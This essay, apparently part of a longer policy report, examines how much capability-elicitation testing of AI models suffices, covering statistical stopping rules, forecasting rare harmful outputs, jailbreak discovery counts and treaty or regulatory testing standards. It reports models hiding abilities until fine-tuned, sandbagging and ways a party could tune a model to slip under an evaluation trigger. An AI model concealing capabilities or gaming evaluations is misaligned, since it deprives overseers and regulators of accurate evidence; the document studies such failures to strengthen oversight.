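The most serious problem is that a new technique can make the score jump. When Kang and colleagues kept an agent built on a DeepSeek model working on software flaws, it gained an average of 1.57 new capabilities per task between its 101st and 200th steps, but only 0.04 between its 501st and 600th. A tester could reasonably have stopped there. The researchers then changed how the agent handled its notes. It restarted from a summary whenever it had tried to give up in four of its last 20 replies, and it had to record goals as unproven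 rather than impossible. On the 21 tasks used to compare the methods, both limited to 2,000 steps, this raised the score from 49.1% to 51.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 53.3% to 67.0% for another model, MiMo. A tester could not have predicted the size of either gain from the earlier curves.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found something similar with agents that train other models. On a set of hard mathematics problems, about 14 million extra tokens produced only one more correct answer, because the agents used them to refine their initial strategy. Fine-tuning can cause an even larger jump. In AISI's auditing game, the scores of a model called Cedar rose sharply after it was trained on a single example.

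A flat curve therefore shows how much more a tester can get from one method. The most a model can do depends on the best possible method, and the curve contains no information about untried methods.

### Failure on every try

Suppose a model fails a task on all n independent tries. If its true success rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the success rate:

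p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1%. At a success rate of 1%, an adversary who makes 1,000 tries will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%.

| Failures in the test | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of success in 1,000 tries at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | More than 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
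| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

To bring the adversary's chance of success down to 5%, the tester needs about 58 failures for every try the adversary might make. For 1,000 tries, that means about 58,400 runs, which would cost $584,000 for one task at $10 a run, AISI's average for a long hacking attempt. The model may be unable to do the task, but failures alone can't establish that.

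The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent, which they often aren't. Test designers tend to write many versions of a few basic prompts, and a model that fails one version will probably fail the others. Kaur roughly corrects for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 300 tries consist of 12 ideas with 25 versions each, and ρ is 0.1, they count as about 88 independent tries, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 3.4%.

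A better method can provide far more evidence than extra attempts. Kaur calculates that, for a harmful behaviour that appears in one answer in a thousand, roughly 4,400 fixed prompts would provide as much evidence as one expert campaign with the q₁ of 0.9 and q₀ of 0.1 used earlier. After several hundred failed attempts, a tester should therefore usually try another method before making several thousand more.

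### Precise scores that are still too low

AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that ends a test early when more runs would barely change the score. Pilditch (2026) explains the method in *Knowing When to Stop*. The tool calculates a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the true score with 97% probability, given the statistical model's assumptions. It ends the test when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points, or when further runs have almost stopped narrowing it.

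Pilditch tried optstop on nine tests with about 2,000 planned runs each. It would have cut 57% to 97% of the runs while changing the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. AISI notes that the reduction would be smaller for a test with fewer planned repeats.

Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because a single success may be what the tester is looking for. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a 5-point target effectively becomes a 1-point target. By the 3/n rule, a tester would then need roughly 300 straight failures instead of 60 to meet the target. None of the nine tests had a score that low, so Pilditch checked this safeguard separately.

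Optstop measures how precisely testers know a model's score under one set-up. If a bad prompt holds a model's score at 20%, the tool will stop once it has measured that score precisely. The tool still helps with elicitation, because testers can use the runs they save to try other prompts and scaffolds.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers can learn more from a failure if they know how close the model came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each of many prompts would get a model to give a particular harmful answer. Even prompts that seemed to fail had a small chance of success. The researchers used the ten highest probabilities to forecast how well the best prompt in a much larger set would work.

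Let Q(n) be the probability of success for roughly the best of n prompts. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n,

−log Q(n) ≈ A n^(−c),

where A and c are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log Q by the same fraction. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q has fallen from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter again, to 2.25, the best of 10,000 prompts will work 0.56% of the time. Another tenfold increase brings it to 1.69, so the best of 100,000 will work about 2% of the time.

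When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the best of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried for misuse forecasts, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a large error for most purposes, but a developer can still use the forecast as a warning about a behaviour that hasn't yet appeared in a test.

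*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a related formula for the chance that at least one of n new prompts is riskier than a set level. If F is the share of prompts at or below that level, the chance is 1 − F^n. If F is 99.9%, 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one above the level.

Both forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. A new jailbreak or an adversary who learns from each reply breaks that assumption. Jones and colleagues studied harmful answers that the models normally refused to give, so their results are mainly about safeguards. The method would be hard to use for a long hacking task, because each run can take hours and a tester can't read the probability of success directly from the model. If every run fails, the tester has no measured probabilities from which to extend the curve.

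An automated tester could still use such forecasts to divide its budget. Jones and colleagues predicted whether it was better to buy many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, they were right 79% of the time.

### Findings seen only once

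Once testers have found some successful approaches, they can use how often each one has turned up to estimate how many they have missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) illustrates this with Shakespeare, whose known works contain 31,534 different words. Of these, 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. Because so many words appear only once, Shakespeare probably knew many others that he never used.

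The Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next finding will be new:

U ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the total number of findings. Suppose a tester has made 200 successful attacks using 40 different approaches, of which 12 appeared once and 6 appeared twice. The chance that the next success will use a new approach is about 12/200, or 6%.

Böhme also estimates the total number of types as S + f₁²/(2f₂), where S is the number seen so far and f₂ the number seen twice. For the tester, this gives 40 + 144/12 = 52, so about 12 approaches are still missing. (For Shakespeare, it gives almost 24,000 unused words.) Nearly a quarter of the approaches in this example are therefore still unknown, so a 6% chance of finding something new may not be a good enough reason to stop. Another of Böhme's formulas predicts that 200 more successes would reveal seven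 or eight of the missing approaches.

A tester who checks the estimate every day and stops the first time it falls below a target may stop too early, because the estimate will sometimes be low by luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit that remains valid however often the tester checks it. They tried it on records of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 types. It took an average of 3,045 correctly labeled sessions to show with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new type of failure.

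Li and colleagues also tested a version in which an AI judge labelled most of the sessions and a more reliable check covered a random sample. This needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. This method would suit an inspectorate whose sessions are cheap to run and whose specialists are busy.

However, the result depends on what counts as new. If staff sort attacks into finer categories, more of them will appear only once, and the search will look less complete. The method also does not measure how much damage a failure could do. Li and colleagues warn that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an extremely unlikely failure could be arbitrarily bad.

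If there have been no successes, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, which does not prove safety. Testers could then count the different lines of attack the agent has tried, since Böhme's method works for any behaviour they can sort into types. If many runs still try something new, the search is unfinished. But if the agent has begun to repeat itself, it may only have run out of ideas. In METR's speedrun, GPT-5.5 produced hundreds of variants largely by changing a few settings, so a count of its ideas could have levelled off long before a human contributor's.

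*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) uses the formula to decide whom to ask next, and an inspectorate can do the same. Suppose an automated tester has made 200 runs at $10 each and found two approaches exactly once that the experts never found. Its next run has about a 1% chance of finding something new, or one new approach for every $1,000. The experts have run 20 sessions at $1,200 each and found three approaches exactly once that the automated tester never found. Their next session has a 15% chance of finding something new, or one new approach for every $8,000. The inspectorate should continue with the automated tester until its rate falls below about 0.13% a run, unless the experts tend to find more serious weaknesses.

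### Overlap between two teams

The fish-counting method used on the invented 40-task test can also help two teams decide when to stop. In the contest over Anthropic's biology filters, people found 48 families of approach, the automated system Anvil found 36, and 30 of these were the same. The estimated total is

N ≈ (48 × 36)/30 = 57.6,

or about 58. Together, they found 54, so only about four families seem to be missing. The teams could stop if they considered four acceptable.

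As before, the estimate is too low if both sides found the easy approaches first, and the error can be large. Suppose there are 90 families, 40 easy and 50 hard. People find 90% of the easy ones and 24% of the hard ones, while Anvil finds 80% and 8%. People would find 36 + 12 = 48 families and Anvil 32 + 4 = 36. If their successes were independent within each group, about 30 families would overlap. These are the same counts as in the contest, but 36 families would be missing instead of the estimated four.

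The estimate can also be too high. If the two sides deliberately look in different places, or a reviewer gives the same approach two names, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total grows. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for automated software testing because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because the findings aren't independent.

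*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes planting flaws and counting how many the testers find, which avoids the need to compare two teams. If the testers find 18 of 20 planted flaws, they probably find about 90% of real flaws that are equally hard to spot. Testers can apply the same idea to hidden abilities by using password-locked models. It is difficult to make the planted examples hard enough, because their designers can plant only what they can think of.

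### When more testing could not change the decision

A regulator may be able to stop before the search is complete, because the only purpose of another week of testing is to improve the decision. Suppose the regulator plans to approve a model that has probability p of being dangerous. Approving a dangerous model would cost C, and delaying a safe one would cost D. Another campaign would detect a real danger with probability q₁ and raise a false alarm with probability q₀. If the regulator would delay the model after an alarm, and the delay would prevent the harm, the campaign is worth

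V = p q₁ C − (1 − p) q₀ D.

The regulator should continue if V is greater than the cost of the campaign. If C is $1 billion, D is $10 million, q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.1 and p is 0.5%, then V is $4.5 million − $1.0 million, or about $3.5 million. A 430-hour expert campaign at $150 an hour costs $64,500, so it is clearly worth running.

If earlier tests have already reduced p to 0.1%, V is about −$0.1 million. An alarm would then be so likely to be false that the regulator should approve the model anyway. The campaign could not change the decision, so there would be no reason to run it even if it were free.

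The rule also lets testers stop once an automated tester has shown that a model exceeds a capability threshold and someone has checked that the result is real, because later failures would not disprove it. Testers would need to continue only if the decision also depended on how cheaply or how often the model succeeds.

Kaur uses the same reasoning to work out how many harmless answers a test needs. With the even odds and 100-to-1 costs of the earlier example, a tester needs 915 harmless answers in a row to distinguish a model that misbehaves in 1% of answers from one that does so half as often. For a rate of 0.01%, the tester needs 92,097. If the tester can't collect that many, the regulator needs another kind of evidence.

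The weakness of this rule is that someone has to supply the numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on best practice for modelling such risks. A company could also get the answer it wants by exaggerating the cost of delay. If D were $200 million instead of $10 million, V would be negative even at p = 0.5%, and testing would stop at once. The regulator should therefore supply the costs before anyone sees the results.

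### What software can decide alone

An automated tester can apply the level curve, the 3/n rule and optstop by itself if software can reliably score each attempt. All three rules use only scores and counts, and the tester can recalculate them after every batch. They are good for deciding when to abandon one method and move to the next.

The other rules need people at particular points. Software can count the approaches that appear only once, but specialists have to decide which attacks count as different. The overlap between teams is most informative when the second team approaches the task differently from the first, so a group of experts is a much better choice than a second copy of the same agent. Officials have to decide how much weight to give the harm from a wrong decision, because that is a political choice.

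People are also needed to judge when to stop looking for new methods, because software can't settle this by counting failures. Suppose a tester has tried ten new techniques in a row and none has raised the score. Even if techniques were independent draws from a fixed pool, the chance that the next one will help could be as high as 26% under the exact version of the 3/n rule. Getting that limit below 5% would take 59 failed techniques. An automated tester can easily produce 59 variations of a prompt, but these may amount to only two or three different ideas. Someone who has seen other models improve unexpectedly is more likely to know which idea is missing. When somebody publishes a new idea, the inspectorate will have to reopen tests that it had good reason to stop.

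## How much testing effort an agreement should require

An agreement that limits what AI models can do has to define how hard someone must try before reporting that a model is below the limit. Otherwise a party could ask a model a few plain questions, record a low score and truthfully claim to have tested it. There are at least five ways to define how much effort is enough. The table gives rough costs for testing one model in one field, using the same pay and token prices as the staffing estimates above.

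| Standard | What an inspector would check | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of hours, tokens and money | Timesheets, logs and invoices | $72,500 for 430 expert hours and 800 long attempts |
| Effort equal to a named adversary's | Whether the testers had the adversary's skills, tools, time and money | $600,000 for ten specialists over three months |
| Effort equal to the developer's own | Whether dangerous abilities got the same tools and budgets as commercial ones | $12,000 for 80 hours of comparing records, plus the tests |
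| Testing until the results satisfy a stopping rule | The calculation, repeated from the raw logs | $240,000 if 80 tasks each fail 300 times |
| A light test with a safety margin | The score and the evidence for the margin | $10,000 for an automated test that already exists |

### Fixed amounts and named adversaries

A fixed amount of testing is the easiest standard to check, but a party can meet it without learning much. It could give the 430 hours to people who know little about the field, or use all its tokens on one bad prompt. The numbers also go out of date. A rule that fixed the budget at 2.5 million tokens would now miss much of what hacking agents can do with 50 million.

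The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary safety framework, set fixed amounts of effort in 2023. A model belonged in a higher-risk class if further work, at less than 1% of its training cost, could give it certain dangerous abilities. Before releasing such a model, the company expected to need "at least many dozens of hours" of red-teaming by world-class experts on each topic. A percentage raises the testing budget as models become more expensive to train, but a developer that learned to train an equally capable model at a tenth of the cost would have to spend only a tenth as much on testing.

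Anthropic dropped the 1% rule in October 2024 and instead required testers to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. The change log in Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company has since replaced, is one example of a standard based on an adversary. Researchers had to show that they couldn't get sufficiently useful results from a model without its safety training, "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They had to do at least basic fine-tuning and consider what scaffolds and expert prompting would add. Extrapolating takes less work than matching an attacker in full, but someone has to estimate the difference between the testers' results and an attacker's.

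The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025), which AI developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, takes a similar approach. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which the code defines as going beyond best practice, and must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. They must also match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model and the tools its ordinary users are likely to have.

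The weakness is that the developer writes the scenarios that determine who those people are. A developer whose scenarios involve only an amateur working for a weekend will have to do very little testing. The code's security rules are more precise, and describe a hostile group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The code doesn't apply this description to elicitation, but an agreement could. Testing 30 models a year in three fields with teams like the one in the table would take 225 full-time testers, which is closer to the size of a nuclear inspectorate than to the size of AISI.

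### Standards that adjust to the model

A requirement to match the effort a developer puts into its own products would rise automatically as the developer's methods improved. If a company built a better scaffold for its coding product, it would have to use an equally good one in its hacking tests. But the inspector would need access to the company's internal records, and the company could hide some of its effort by recording product tuning as ordinary training. A developer that is bad at elicitation would have to do little, and a government laboratory that sells nothing might have no product tests to use for comparison.

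A stopping rule also adapts, because testing continues for as long as it is productive. But a party could choose a weak method whose scores level off early. The agreement should therefore require the results to satisfy the rule under several methods, including fine-tuning, and let the inspectorate choose at least one of them. It should also limit spending and specify what happens if the money runs out before the rule is satisfied. The EU code's appendix on testing contains no numerical stopping rule.

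A light test with a safety margin is the least demanding standard because the margin allows for an imperfect score. Anthropic's first policy set its tests to give a warning slightly below the level that worried the company. It also required a sixfold buffer to leave room for further scaling before a model reached a capability threshold. In its online history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one field weren't designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict one. Some tests also lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several tries. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but it dropped the sixfold requirement along with the 1% rule.

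The EU code still allows a lighter form of testing. A developer can skip parts of the full process if, on tests of both general and dangerous abilities, its new model scores no higher than a model already judged safe. The developer must allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but the code doesn't specify a width.

A party could defeat this standard by tuning a model to fail the light test, or by basing the margin on older models from which experts drew out little extra capability. Testing general abilities makes the tuning harder to hide, because a model that is excellent at software engineering but very poor at hacking should be examined more closely.

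### What current texts leave open

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes into the most detail about resources. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. Testers should be qualified, for example by a relevant PhD or three years' experience. They must have "adequate" staff, computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that lower the score. Assessments should also consider the computing resources available when the model is in use. But the code sets no minimum number of tokens, tries or expert hours.

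SecureBio had 15 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which isn't necessarily a breach because the 20 days are only an example. The term "adequate" can still apply as methods change, but it makes a violation hard to prove. A developer that hires outside evaluators may even rely on their own assurance that they have enough staff. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so regulators have had little time to settle what "adequate" means.

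In its current policy, which is vaguer, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that its models are dangerous, but doesn't set a standard for elicitation or specify how much testing it will do. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only in some cases, such as when a model has passed the AI research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and is well reasoned, so they could object to weak elicitation, but the policy doesn't require them to test the model.

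According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's framework treats "any one-time capability elicitation" as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. If a first score is only a lower bound, the company needs either a margin or repeated testing before it can call a model safe. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to develop better elicitation techniques for risks it doesn't yet formally track.

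The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had reported with the EU code's elicitation clause. Google DeepMind reported using scaffolds and tools, and making between 10 and 50 attempts on hacking tests. On AI research tasks, it reported either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way. A rule that counted only total hours would treat these as equal, even though a task that needs an hour of continuous work can't be finished in a 45-minute run.

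Anthropic and OpenAI also reported that they tested versions of their models without the usual refusals. The institute found nothing about elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Some of these companies may have done elicitation without reporting it, but an inspector couldn't give them credit for that.

Illinois passed a law in July that requires independent audits. The laws in California and New York don't require them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the requirement takes effect in 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. The audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes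 Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but it is unclear what those would be for elicitation.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the bill, requires auditors to have worked with experts in frontier AI safety and gives them access to unredacted documents. It doesn't mention elicitation or how much testing anyone must do. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework and complied with it, and could do so without running the model. A developer that commits to little in its framework could therefore pass easily. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU, so vague commitments by companies may also lead to vague laws.

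### Whether experts must always take part

Automated testing has worked well wherever software can score the result. Anvil matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 pairings on biology filters, and agents took over Zero Energy without help. A party that disputes an automated result can ask for a rerun, which rival governments may value more than a slightly higher score. For the price of one 430-hour expert campaign, an inspectorate could buy about 6,450 long hacking attempts.

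OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke may come closest to defending automated testing alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports his view that automation has helped the company strike "a good balance". He praises automation there without claiming that it is enough, and OpenAI kept its expert tests. When one method is tried thousands of times, each additional attempt tends to reveal less, and the repetition doesn't help much where nobody can score the results quickly.

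The best reason for always involving experts is that an automated tester may not know the technique that would unlock a model's abilities. The model will then score low, and experts won't test it if the rule is to call them in only after a high score. Cedar, one of the two models that were hiding abilities in AISI's auditing game, seemed the safest of the five until the testers fine-tuned it.

The EU code comes close to requiring experts every time, since every full assessment needs qualified testers and normally independent outside evaluators too. But those experts could comply by running automated tests, because the code doesn't require them to question the model themselves. Always using experts would also cost about six times as much as automation for each extra model. Experts can miss things too, as the human team did when it first judged Cedar fit to deploy.

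The third position is to test every model automatically and call in experts when a score comes near the threshold or the field is hard to automate. OpenAI most clearly holds a similar view. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated tests for frequent use, along with expert-led "deep dives". Anthropic's 2025 policy also had two stages, with a full assessment only if a model had become notably more capable or six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, an example written for the EU code, has sections on safety margins and open-ended red-teaming.

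This approach uses experts where they are most likely to change the decision, and seems the best choice for an agreement that covers several fields. It also needs some random expert tests, because of models like Cedar, and it saves less money on the most advanced models. In February, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it wanted. In AI research, nearly every leading model may now be close enough to the threshold to need expert testing.

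### A two-stage test

Suppose an agreement covers hacking, biology and AI research, and sets a threshold of 30 out of 40 tasks in each field. (The scores and margins here are invented.) In the first round, an automated tester gets a version of the model with its safeguards off and a private set of tasks. It makes ten attempts at each task with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, uses several scaffolds, and fine-tunes the model on correct examples of each kind of task. Staff then read enough of the records to remove false successes and rerun broken attempts.

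The inspectorate next needs a margin for the tasks experts would have added to the automated score. In its last 19 comparisons, experts added at most 10. If the new model resembles the earlier ones, each of the 20 models is equally likely to have the largest gain, so there is at most a 5% chance that experts would add more than 10. The inspectorate allows another 5 tasks, based on judgement, for abilities that both the experts and the automated agents would miss.

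The total margin is therefore 15 tasks, and the inspectorate calls in experts whenever the automated score is 15 or more. After the experts finish, the margin shrinks to the allowance of 5 tasks.

| Test | Automated score | Decision about experts | Joint score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, hacking | 9 | Not needed, since 9 + 15 = 24 | – | Passes |
| Model A, biology | 9 | Needed, because software can't score the laboratory plans | 16 | Passes, since 16 + 5 = 21 |
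| Model B, hacking | 17 | Needed, since 17 + 15 = 32 | 22 | Passes, since 22 + 5 = 27 |
| Model B, AI research | 20 | Needed, since 20 + 15 = 35 | 27 | Counts as above the threshold, since 27 + 5 = 32 |
| Model C, hacking | 33 | Needed only to confirm the successes | – | Above the threshold |

Model B's result in AI research doesn't prove that it has the ability, so the agreement has to settle in advance which party has the burden of proof. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly describes "treating" three models as highly capable in hacking and biology. An agreement could adopt the same rule and let a party appeal by paying for a second expert team. If that team drew out no further ability, the inspectorate might accept a smaller allowance.

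Even if the score doesn't trigger expert testing, the inspectorate should call in experts if refusals or broken tools spoiled many attempts, if the developer got a higher score than the automated tester, or if the model improved greatly on general tests but not at all on tests of dangerous capabilities.

If experts took part in a third of the 90 tests each year, random checks could cover some of the remaining 60. Repeating six of those with experts would take 2,580 hours and cost about $387,000 at $150 an hour. If the automated round had wrongly passed one test in ten, and experts always spotted such errors, six checks would have a 47% chance of catching at least one error. Three years of checks would have an 85% chance. Including the checks, experts would work about 15,500 hours a year, compared with 38,700 if they took part in every test.

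A party that knew the trigger could try to tune its model to score 14. The inspectorate should therefore keep its tasks secret, replace some of them regularly, and choose the models for random checks only after the automated round.

### Revising the requirement

Governments can take years to amend a treaty, so the agreement should name the standard and leave the numbers to a technical annex that is easier to change. The inspectorate could review the token budget every six months by rerunning a sample of failed tasks with five times as many tokens. If the success rate rose by more than, say, 2 percentage points, the larger budget would become the new minimum. AISI's increase from 10 million tokens to 50 million would have met this test.

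It may also help to set the minimum testing budget in money. If token prices fall, a fixed sum buys more tokens for testers, as it does for criminals, while a fixed number of tokens would become a weaker test each year. But the same sum buys fewer tokens on expensive models, so the annex could require a fixed sum or a fixed number of tokens, whichever gives the larger budget.

The inspectorate should also revise the margin by replacing the oldest of the 19 comparisons with each new expert test. The margin would grow if experts began to add more to the scores. If a newly published technique raised the scores of several tested models by more than the allowance of 5 tasks, the inspectorate would have to retest every model that had passed narrowly. It should update its description of the adversary too, because an amateur can now rent an agent that writes scaffolds.

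Frequent reviews can lead to rushed elicitation, which is why Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six. But at the growth rates AISI has estimated, the time horizon of the best hacking models would grow between 2.4-fold and fourfold in six months. The six-month schedule therefore suits reviews of the testing methods, while each new model needs its own test before anyone uses it.

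A government whose model would fail under a larger testing budget has a reason to oppose the increase. The agreement could therefore let increases take effect automatically unless most parties vote against them, and require a majority vote for any reduction.
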